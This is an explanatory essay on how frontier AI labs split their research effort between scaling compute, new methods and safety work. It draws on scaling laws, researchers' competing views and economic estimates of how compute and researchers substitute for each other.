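# How AI labs divide their research effort between scaling compute and other research

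## What is being divided, and four ways to count it

A frontier lab is a company, or part of one, that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Developing and running these models takes computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time, or money. The labs' researchers have to decide how to use it. A common complaint is that they mostly use it to train bigger models, and that new ideas and safety get what is left over. Checking this takes some care, because "effort" can mean chips, money, people or papers, and the same lab can look quite different under each measure.

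### From experiment to product

AI labs use compute both to develop models and to run them for customers, which engineers call inference. Research compute covers the development process, from the first small experiment to the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) describe this process in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Researchers try out ideas at several sizes, use existing models to generate synthetic data for later models to learn from, and train some models that the lab never releases. The final training run comes last and produces the named model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, which turns the text predictor into something people can use. Denain and Wu find that this final run accounts for less than half of research compute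 spending.

Labs run inference for their own staff as well as for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) use the term internal inference for the coding agents that staff run, evaluations of new models, and part of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Producing the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is to train.

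Many of these uses compete for the same hardware. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a financial filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company adds that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so chip time given to one team is usually time that another team wanted. The pool is not perfectly fungible, though. Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly.

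### What scaling buys

Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) while keeping the method largely the same. Labs came to trust it because models improve predictably with scale. During training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure its error with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how the loss falls as compute, data or model size grows.

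Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L depended on the compute C like this:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a fitted constant with no deeper meaning. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which lowers it by roughly 11%. A loss of 3.0, in the natural-logarithm units that Kaplan and colleagues used, would fall to about 2.67, and the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise, on a geometric average, from about 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

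That gain was attractive because it was reliable, even though it looks small. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and seemingly important design details hardly mattered. For example, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the top of their range, though they noted that performance must flatten out eventually.

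Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Under the earlier rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller as a run progresses. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it is.

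They then tested the fit with a large training run. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher used the same compute budget, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and improved on Gopher's score by more than 7% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers many subjects.

Hoffmann and colleagues observe that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. A scaling law lets a lab make its mistakes on cheap runs and estimate fairly well the loss that the expensive run will reach. Labs have no such forecast for a new idea, and this difference is important to anyone who approves a budget.

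The forecast has limits. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, but the loss can't fall below E, because some of what people write is unpredictable to any model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical fits, since different experimental settings can give different slopes, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats why the power law arises as an open question. Developers have also moved away from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train some small models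 on far more data than the ratio recommends. Loss is also only a proxy for what customers want, which is a model that can carry out tasks.

### Two divisions that people confuse

The complaint about labs conflates two divisions of research effort. The first is within capability research, which aims to make models able to do more. A lab can pursue that by scaling or by looking for new methods, such as a different architecture or a better way of choosing data. Researchers call it algorithmic progress when better methods or data give the same performance for less compute. The second division is between all capability research and safety research, which aims to prevent models from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or misaligned goals.

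One division can change without the other. A lab could stop building bigger models and use the freed chips to research new architectures without changing its safety team. So someone who thinks labs neglect new ideas and someone who thinks they neglect safety may want quite different changes.

Neither boundary is sharp. Using reinforcement learning to get language models to reason at length, by rewarding correct answers, was a new method that took experiments to make work. Once it worked, labs could get further gains by giving it more compute, which is scaling on any definition, and a single training run may well serve both purposes. Researchers also use scaling laws to judge new methods. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the standard design, which writes text token by token, with a rival that fills it in over several passes. It fits a scaling law to each kind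 of model and looks at the slopes and the gaps between the curves. In a lab's records of chip use, a project like that would appear as a series of training runs at increasing sizes, and nothing would mark it as a search for new ideas.

Training a model to follow instructions is both capability and safety work. A model that does what its developers intend is a much better product, and it is also less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding them. Anyone counting research effort needs a rule for such cases. Dean and Larsen classify any compute that improves capabilities as capability work, even if the work also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately lean the same way. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects to get around a cap on capability compute, so they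 would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. This seems sensible for enforcing a cap, but it will tend to understate how much safety work a lab does.

### Four counts

People who propose rules for AI development tend to favour counting compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic includes its compute allocation among the three things it reports about itself. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Counting compute largely misses work that needs few chips, such as a month a researcher spends working out on paper why a scheme for supervising models would fail. Westover and Sheffield deliberately treat such work as negligible.

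The answer also depends on which total the share is measured against. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a lab's disclosure, in which capability research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4%, and classifiers that detect misuse another 4%, with customers and idle chips making up the rest. If all of the other research is safety research, then safety is 4% of that lab's total compute and about 6% of its research compute, or 8% of the total if the classifiers also count as safety. The split also differs depending on whether it is counted in dollars or operations. Denain and Wu point out that a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and machines wait between runs.

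A count of spending includes salaries, which a count of chips leaves out. But company accounts sort spending by what the company bought, and rarely by the purpose of the research. Epoch AI divides spending at three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and none of these categories separates safety research from capability research. Epoch also could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

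A headcount shows how many people work on a problem, but not how much compute each of them has. It also leaves out the AI agents that now do part of the work. Epoch AI's data page *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month, which a headcount would not show.

Publications are the easiest of the four for an outsider to count, but they leave out any research a lab keeps private. A lab that publishes its safety findings but keeps its training methods secret will therefore seem to devote more of its research effort to safety than it does.

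These counts can differ even when all of them are accurate. For example, a lab might have 100 researchers, 15 of them on safety, with each safety researcher using 36% as much compute as a colleague elsewhere in the lab. The big training runs count toward the colleagues' total. If each colleague uses one unit, the 85 colleagues use 85 units and the safety researchers use 15 × 0.36 = 5.4. Safety then has 15% of the researchers but 5.4 / 90.4, or about 6%, of the research compute. The lower figure happens to match the share that Anthropic has reported for one week of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

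Working backwards from the 6% is much harder. The figure fits the imaginary lab, but it would also fit a lab with 6% of its researchers on safety, each with as much compute as everyone else, or one with 30% on safety, each with about 15% as much compute as a researcher outside safety.

Which count better measures "effort" depends on how people and chips combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that each limits the other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and chips are of little use without experiments to run. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which AI software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling compute alone would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.37, while doubling both inputs would double it. Weighting the imaginary lab's two shares in the same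 way gives 0.15^0.55 × 0.06^0.45, or about 10%. That number is unreliable because the formula describes software progress in general, and some safety work needs far less compute.

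## The view that scaling has crowded out new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to establish scaling, now argues that it has left the field short of ideas. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before starting Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company meant to do research without the pressure of selling products. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research", when people tinkered with many methods to see what would work, and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

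He says those years are approximate, and he has dated the periods differently before. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes him telling Reuters in 2024 that "The 2010s were the age of scaling", but he later described that decade as one of research. His explanation of why the labs all went the same way is more useful than his dates.

### How a safe bet becomes everyone's bet

The recipe for pre-training was to put more compute and data into a larger network and get a better result. Sutskever says companies love this because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Funding research is riskier, because a manager has to tell researchers to go away and come up with something, and they may not.

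Sara Hooker, who led AI research at the model developer Cohere, had described the same incentive a year earlier. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls size "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains". Building bigger models also suits companies that plan by the quarter, since proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing an untried training method.

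Every company faces the same choice, so they all bet on scaling. Sutskever says that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone began doing the same thing, which left the field with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He thinks this shortage of ideas is also why the labs have all settled on the same long-term goal, AI that improves itself.

Focusing on scaling could be a bad outcome even if no lab is being foolish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scaled-up training run reliably adds 10 units of value, while an untested idea has a 5% chance of adding 300 and otherwise adds nothing. The idea is worth more on average (15 units), but a manager who backs it will have nothing to show 95% of the time. Twenty cautious labs will therefore all scale. If each had tried a different idea instead, and the ideas succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one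 success would have been 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Sutskever expects that when one company finds a better approach, its product will at least show rivals that something different is possible, and they will try to work out how it was done. A lab that funds the search therefore can't count on keeping the reward, which gives it another reason to leave the search to others.

Sutskever expects the age of scaling to end partly because the supply of pre-training data is finite. He also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, though he thinks it would certainly make a difference. He sees a deeper problem in that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also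 does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, and that labs make this worse when they design reinforcement-learning tasks with the public benchmarks in mind.

In the interview he says that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", but that models will continue to improve. He later clarified on X that he expects scaling to keep delivering improvements without stalling, while "something important" stays missing (The Decoder, 2025). He thinks the companies that rely on scaling could still earn "stupendous" revenue. He expects the missing piece, an AI that learns as well as a person does, in 5 to 20 years.

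### Whether a new idea needs a big computer

As evidence, Sutskever notes that some famous advances came from small experiments. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, used two graphics chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used between 8 and 64 chips from 2017. He says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them, and he argues that compute is now large enough that ideas are scarcer.

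Patel reasonably objects that the transformer took over the field because it kept working as people tested it at larger and larger scales, not because of the results from those 64 chips. He asks how SSI, if it has 50 ideas, will know which one is the next transformer. Sutskever agrees about the history but thinks SSI has enough money to find out. It has raised $3 billion, and he argues that much of its rivals' larger budgets goes on inference, sales staff and product features. Patel points to public estimates that OpenAI alone spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answers that big labs have more projects and more kinds of data to handle, so their research compute "becomes fragmented".

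This defence of SSI creates a difficulty for the wider argument. If a few dozen chips are enough to find the next transformer, many universities and start-ups could have found it, so the labs can't have deprived new ideas of compute by using their own chips to scale. Scaling must have used up something else, most plausibly the attention of talented researchers and their funders. That version of the claim is believable, but a lab's records of chip use would be little help in testing it. A count of people would be more useful, provided that it recorded what they were working on.

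### Hooker's case against size

Sutskever accepts that scaling works but regrets what it displaced, while Hooker argues that it improves models less than the labs believe. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Her 2024 essay had already plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard to show that such results were not flukes. Over that period, more and more of the models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

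Hooker attributes the change to better data and methods. Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, greatly improves performance while adding little compute. So does distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Hooker also thinks that people read too much into scaling laws. These laws reliably predict pre-training loss, but she calls the results for tasks that users care about "murky or inconsistent", a phrase quoted in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

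In a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker also describes removing 90% of the parameters from an image-recognition network after training. With some methods of choosing which parameters to remove, the network lost only about 3% of its performance, mostly on rare examples. She concludes that developers devote enormous resources to larger models so that they can learn a small, unusual part of the data.

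Her account of crowding out also differs from Sutskever's, because compute is central to it. The cost of large models, she writes, "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress", and industry labs stopped publishing to protect their commercial advantage. The field lost many of the people who might have tried something else, and researchers outside the labs could see less of what the labs had learned. Hooker is fairly optimistic that if gains from compute become less reliable, computer scientists can return to more interesting work, such as shaping the training data deliberately or designing models and their interfaces together.

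The comparisons of small and large models are weaker evidence than they look. They mostly compare a newer model with an older one, so the method changes along with the size. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more data. And a distilled model owes part of its ability to the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Hooker acknowledges in her lecture that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. Her examples do show that a good method can improve a model as much as a very large increase in size.

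Researchers, many of them at the large labs, developed or greatly improved instruction tuning, training on human preferences and step-by-step reasoning during the supposed age of scaling. Scaling plainly left room for research of that kind. But all of these methods improve the same sort of language model, and a researcher with a different sort of system in mind could see them as refinements of a single idea.

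*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) extends the complaint from research methods to the choice of problems. It disputes the assumption that every interesting problem in AI needs a large model. If researchers accept that assumption, work that would run well on a modest computer starts to look unimportant, and some questions go unstudied.

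### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different sort of system in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Predicting the next token suits text, which is already made of discrete symbols, but it suits video badly because nobody can predict every leaf and ripple in the next frame. A model that tries will waste its capacity on details that don't matter.

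LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and leave out the unpredictable detail. Such a system would learn mainly by observing the world, and would plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best. In the paper, LeCun also criticizes current models for reasoning only in very limited ways. That criticism is much weaker now that language models have learned to reason at length in text, but his argument about physical prediction doesn't depend on it.

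LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. In Patel's interview, Sutskever is only partly persuaded by this example. He says evolution may have given people excellent vision before they learn to drive, and he remembers recognising cars perfectly well at five. He finds mathematics and programming more convincing examples, because people learn them well even though their distant ancestors never needed them.

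Sutskever and LeCun therefore disagree about what scaling has crowded out. Sutskever is looking for a better principle of learning and has great faith that deep learning can supply it. LeCun thinks the labs are scaling the wrong kind of model. If he is right, a lab could devote half its compute to new methods for language models and still neglect the research that matters most.

### What other researchers expect

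Many academics agree with these critics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI (2025) published the panel's report in March, with a chapter on the diversity of research approaches. The panel also ran a survey, which 475 people answered. According to TechSpot, 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.

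The result is weak evidence of opinion inside the labs. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% came from companies. Since 24% of all respondents did not call success unlikely, all the corporate respondents could have been in that group.

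The question was also about whether scaling will reach AGI. A researcher could doubt that it will and still think it the best use of the next billion dollars, or expect it to succeed and still regret the lack of alternatives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the report, came closer to the crowding-out claim when he told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling had come without a comparable effort to understand it.

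### Interests, dates and the gains of 2026

The leading critics all stand to gain if they are right. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* observes that SSI has far less money than its competitors, so it helps Sutskever if investors believe money matters less than ideas. Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, and TechCrunch's *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* describes the company as a bet that scaling language models has become inefficient. LeCun has started a company to build the kind of system he recommends.

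Self-interest doesn't fully explain this view, though. In April 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever said in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that scaling had driven much of the earlier progress. He said this would change a little, since large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure. His claim was milder than his later one, but he had no rival company to promote. Hooker also wrote her 2024 essay before Adaption Labs was founded, but she was then at Cohere, which made two of the small models in her examples.

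A more serious problem for the critics is that most of these arguments date from 2024 and 2025, when progress seemed to many people to be slowing. Dubach reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that GPT-5 was only a marginal improvement on GPT-4, and treats it as a textbook case of diminishing returns. Models then made large gains in 2026, enough to solve open problems in mathematics, so it was wrong to take GPT-5 as a sign that little was left to gain. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling because it used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the newsletter Transformer. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from late 2024, had already called it premature to declare the death of model scaling.

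The gains count less against Sutskever's view, since he had said that improvement would continue. They do weaken his suggestion that models do well on benchmarks because labs train them on similar tasks, since no one can train a model on the answer to an open problem. But a computer can often check mathematical work, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. A better test of his view would be whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a few hours of practice and feedback. Hooker was still making a version of this point in June 2026. In Goldman (2026), *The AI industry spent years chasing bigger models. Now it’s chasing efficiency*, she complains that a model's knowledge is essentially fixed once training ends, so companies pay repeatedly for the same mistakes. Rodrigo Liang, who runs the chip company SambaNova, replied that scale still matters for now.

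Scaling still has diminishing returns in a narrow sense. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last, and this was as true in the years of rapid progress as in the disappointing ones. We also can't infer from the gains what a more varied field would have achieved with the same money, because nobody has tested that.

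One weakness of Sutskever's forecast is that very little could count against it. Models may improve for years while "something important" remains missing, and he won't say what it is. He told Patel that he has many opinions about how to make machines learn as people do, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them. His claim that nobody is having ideas is also hard to check. If he keeps his best ideas private, his competitors probably do too, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether labs lack ideas or just aren't publishing them.

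### Variety and amount

Much of the argument about crowding out conflates how much research labs do with how varied it is. If five labs each run 20 projects on new methods, the field explores 100 ideas when no projects overlap but only 20 when every lab runs the same ones, even though each lab spends the same amount on research in both cases. Sutskever's complaint that everyone does the same thing is mainly about the second case.

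So a lab can't answer him by showing that it spends heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs take less than half of research compute spending counts against the simpler complaint that labs do nothing but train the next big model, but the labs could still all be running similar experiments. A field with very little research outside scaling could also be varied, if each small project pursued a different idea.

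Evidence about variety is much harder to get than evidence about spending. As one clue, Patel mentions how alike different companies' language models are. Sutskever attributes this to the companies pre-training on much the same data, and says differences begin to appear in reinforcement learning, where each company invents its own tasks. If he is right, some of the similarity comes from the shared data and would persist however a lab divided its budget, as long as its models began with the same pre-training.

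## The view that scaling deserves the effort and contains research

People who defend the labs' emphasis on scaling make three claims. The oldest is that general methods using a lot of compute have repeatedly beaten methods that researchers built by hand. The second is that labs already put about as much effort into new ideas as into scaling. The third is that researchers need compute to find and test ideas, so buying chips is partly a way of paying for research. These claims don't depend on each other, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

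### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

His main examples follow the same pattern. Most chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

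Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps right away and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper. Far more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

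Sutton's argument is weaker support for today's labs than people often assume. He advises researchers on which methods to look for, and somebody had to invent learning from self-play before anyone could scale it. He also reasons from the falling price of computation. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Moore's law improves hardware about 32-fold in ten years, while the compute behind notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which compounds to more than a millionfold in a decade. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth, and companies have paid for the rest with money they could have spent on something else.

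Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his "bitter lesson". In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what works, to overtake language models, and said this would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

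Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and that models trained this way had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He also said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it in practice, though he admitted he was speculating about why. The labs have since moved some way towards his position by using reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. But their models still do most of this learning before release, while Sutton wants systems that keep learning as they work.

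### Half scaling, half innovation

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in late 2025 that "effectively 50% of our effort is on scaling and 50% is on innovation", and that he was betting AGI would need both. The host, Hannah Fry, had asked how the new Gemini 3 model could lead so many benchmarks when people had expected scaling to hit a wall. Hassabis said he had never really seen a wall, although new models no longer doubled performance across the board.

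Hassabis didn't say how he measured the split. The figure could refer to researchers, chips or money, and he introduced it with "you can think of it as", which suggests a rough impression. We also don't know what total he was halving. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that companies now have to "balance serving with training", so serving customers also uses some of the chips. Some projects would fit in either half. In the same podcast answer, Hassabis mentioned the worry that labs will run out of training data, and he called both this and the possible ways around it, such as synthetic data, research questions.

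Around the same time, Hassabis also said that labs must push scaling to the maximum. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that the company should scale as far as its chips allow while half of its researchers look for something new, but they are hard to reconcile if both are about dividing the same chips.

Hassabis, like Sutskever, has a commercial reason to stress innovation. In a later interview with Harry Stebbings (transcribed by Versolexis as *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*), he credits Google's research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He adds that the returns to scaling are still very substantial, though a bit smaller than at first, and that labs able to invent new algorithms will have a growing advantage. His 50/50 figure is poor evidence of how Google DeepMind divides its resources, but it shows that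 the head of a leading lab doesn't expect scaling alone to be enough.

### Why new ideas need compute

Economists have a precise way to ask whether compute and new ideas compete. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat a lab's research effort F as the product of two inputs, compute K and labour L. They call K research compute, but they mean only the compute for experiments and leave out the training of released models. They combine the two inputs in a constant-elasticity production function:

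F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, since more of one is then of little use without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli uses.

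Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, so that its research effort, F, is 1. It then doubles its researchers without buying more chips. If σ is 0.5, F rises to 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½), or about 1.33. The table gives the result for other values of σ, and for a very large increase in researchers.

| σ | Research effort with 2 times the labour | Research effort with 900 times the labour |
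|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | just under 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exact value of σ makes little difference when a lab doubles its staff, unless σ is close to zero, but it largely determines how much research effort the lab would gain from a much larger increase. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers could more than double the lab's research effort without more chips.

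If compute and researchers are strong complements, a lab that wants more new ideas has to buy compute for its researchers, so a large chip budget doesn't show that it neglects them. If one can easily replace the other, the lab could hire more people instead. In both cases, the argument applies only to compute for experiments, not to spending more on the final training run, which uses chips that researchers could have used for experiments.

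Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how each lab's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Labs moved so strongly towards compute that wages made up a shrinking share of their total spending on compute and staff. When buyers spend a larger share of their money on something after its price falls, they are using it to replace something else. This version of the estimate gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

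Their other version counts experiments near the size of the lab's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The same shift in spending then has the opposite meaning, because labs were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily manage without it. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

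The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers need. The first version is closer to the truth if a test of fixed size can show whether an idea works, and the second is closer if tests have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first version were right, but they have better data for that version.

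Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no records of experimental compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not affect the estimates, because the regression uses logarithms and a constant factor drops out. A ratio that changed over the years could bias both estimates, especially the second, where the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

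Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They also cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments. They suggest that the ideal test would be for a lab to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, and that a much cheaper one would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

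### What researchers at the labs say

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) comes closest to that survey. The research group interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

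Most of the interviewees said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, far below 900. In the table above, that would put σ somewhere between 0.5 and 1. This is only a rough comparison, because they were estimating the pace of progress with growing compute, while compute is fixed in the table.

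The limit applies less to some kinds of research. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, uses little compute and depends more on talent. Small experiments also cost little to run, and most of their cost tends to be the time spent writing code. That makes them a promising use of extra labour, but only if the results hold for larger models, and one interviewee warned that some don't. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that had tested it only on the smaller models might have given up on it.

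Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a very small sample, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before coding agents were widely used. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code is now that much quicker to write, compute is probably a tighter limit than it was when the interviews took place.

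The record of who invented what also supports this view. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most of their competitors. But these companies also attract the best-paid researchers, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. It also describes an incentive for the richest labs to stick to methods they trust, because a failed gamble costs more when the training run is bigger. Labs with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that would save it.

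### Where better methods came from

Whether ideas need large tests is partly a historical question, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to answer it by experiment. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and asked which inventions were responsible.

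The researchers first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. The separate gains, including the gain from moving to the transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. The gain measured at small scale was therefore far below the 22,000-fold figure.

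Their explanation is that one invention, the transformer, becomes more valuable as compute grows. They compared it with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data also becomes more useful with scale, and contributes a factor of 3.7. All the inventions whose benefit stays the same at every size contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. Multiplying these by the transformer's factor gives a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for 88% of the total.

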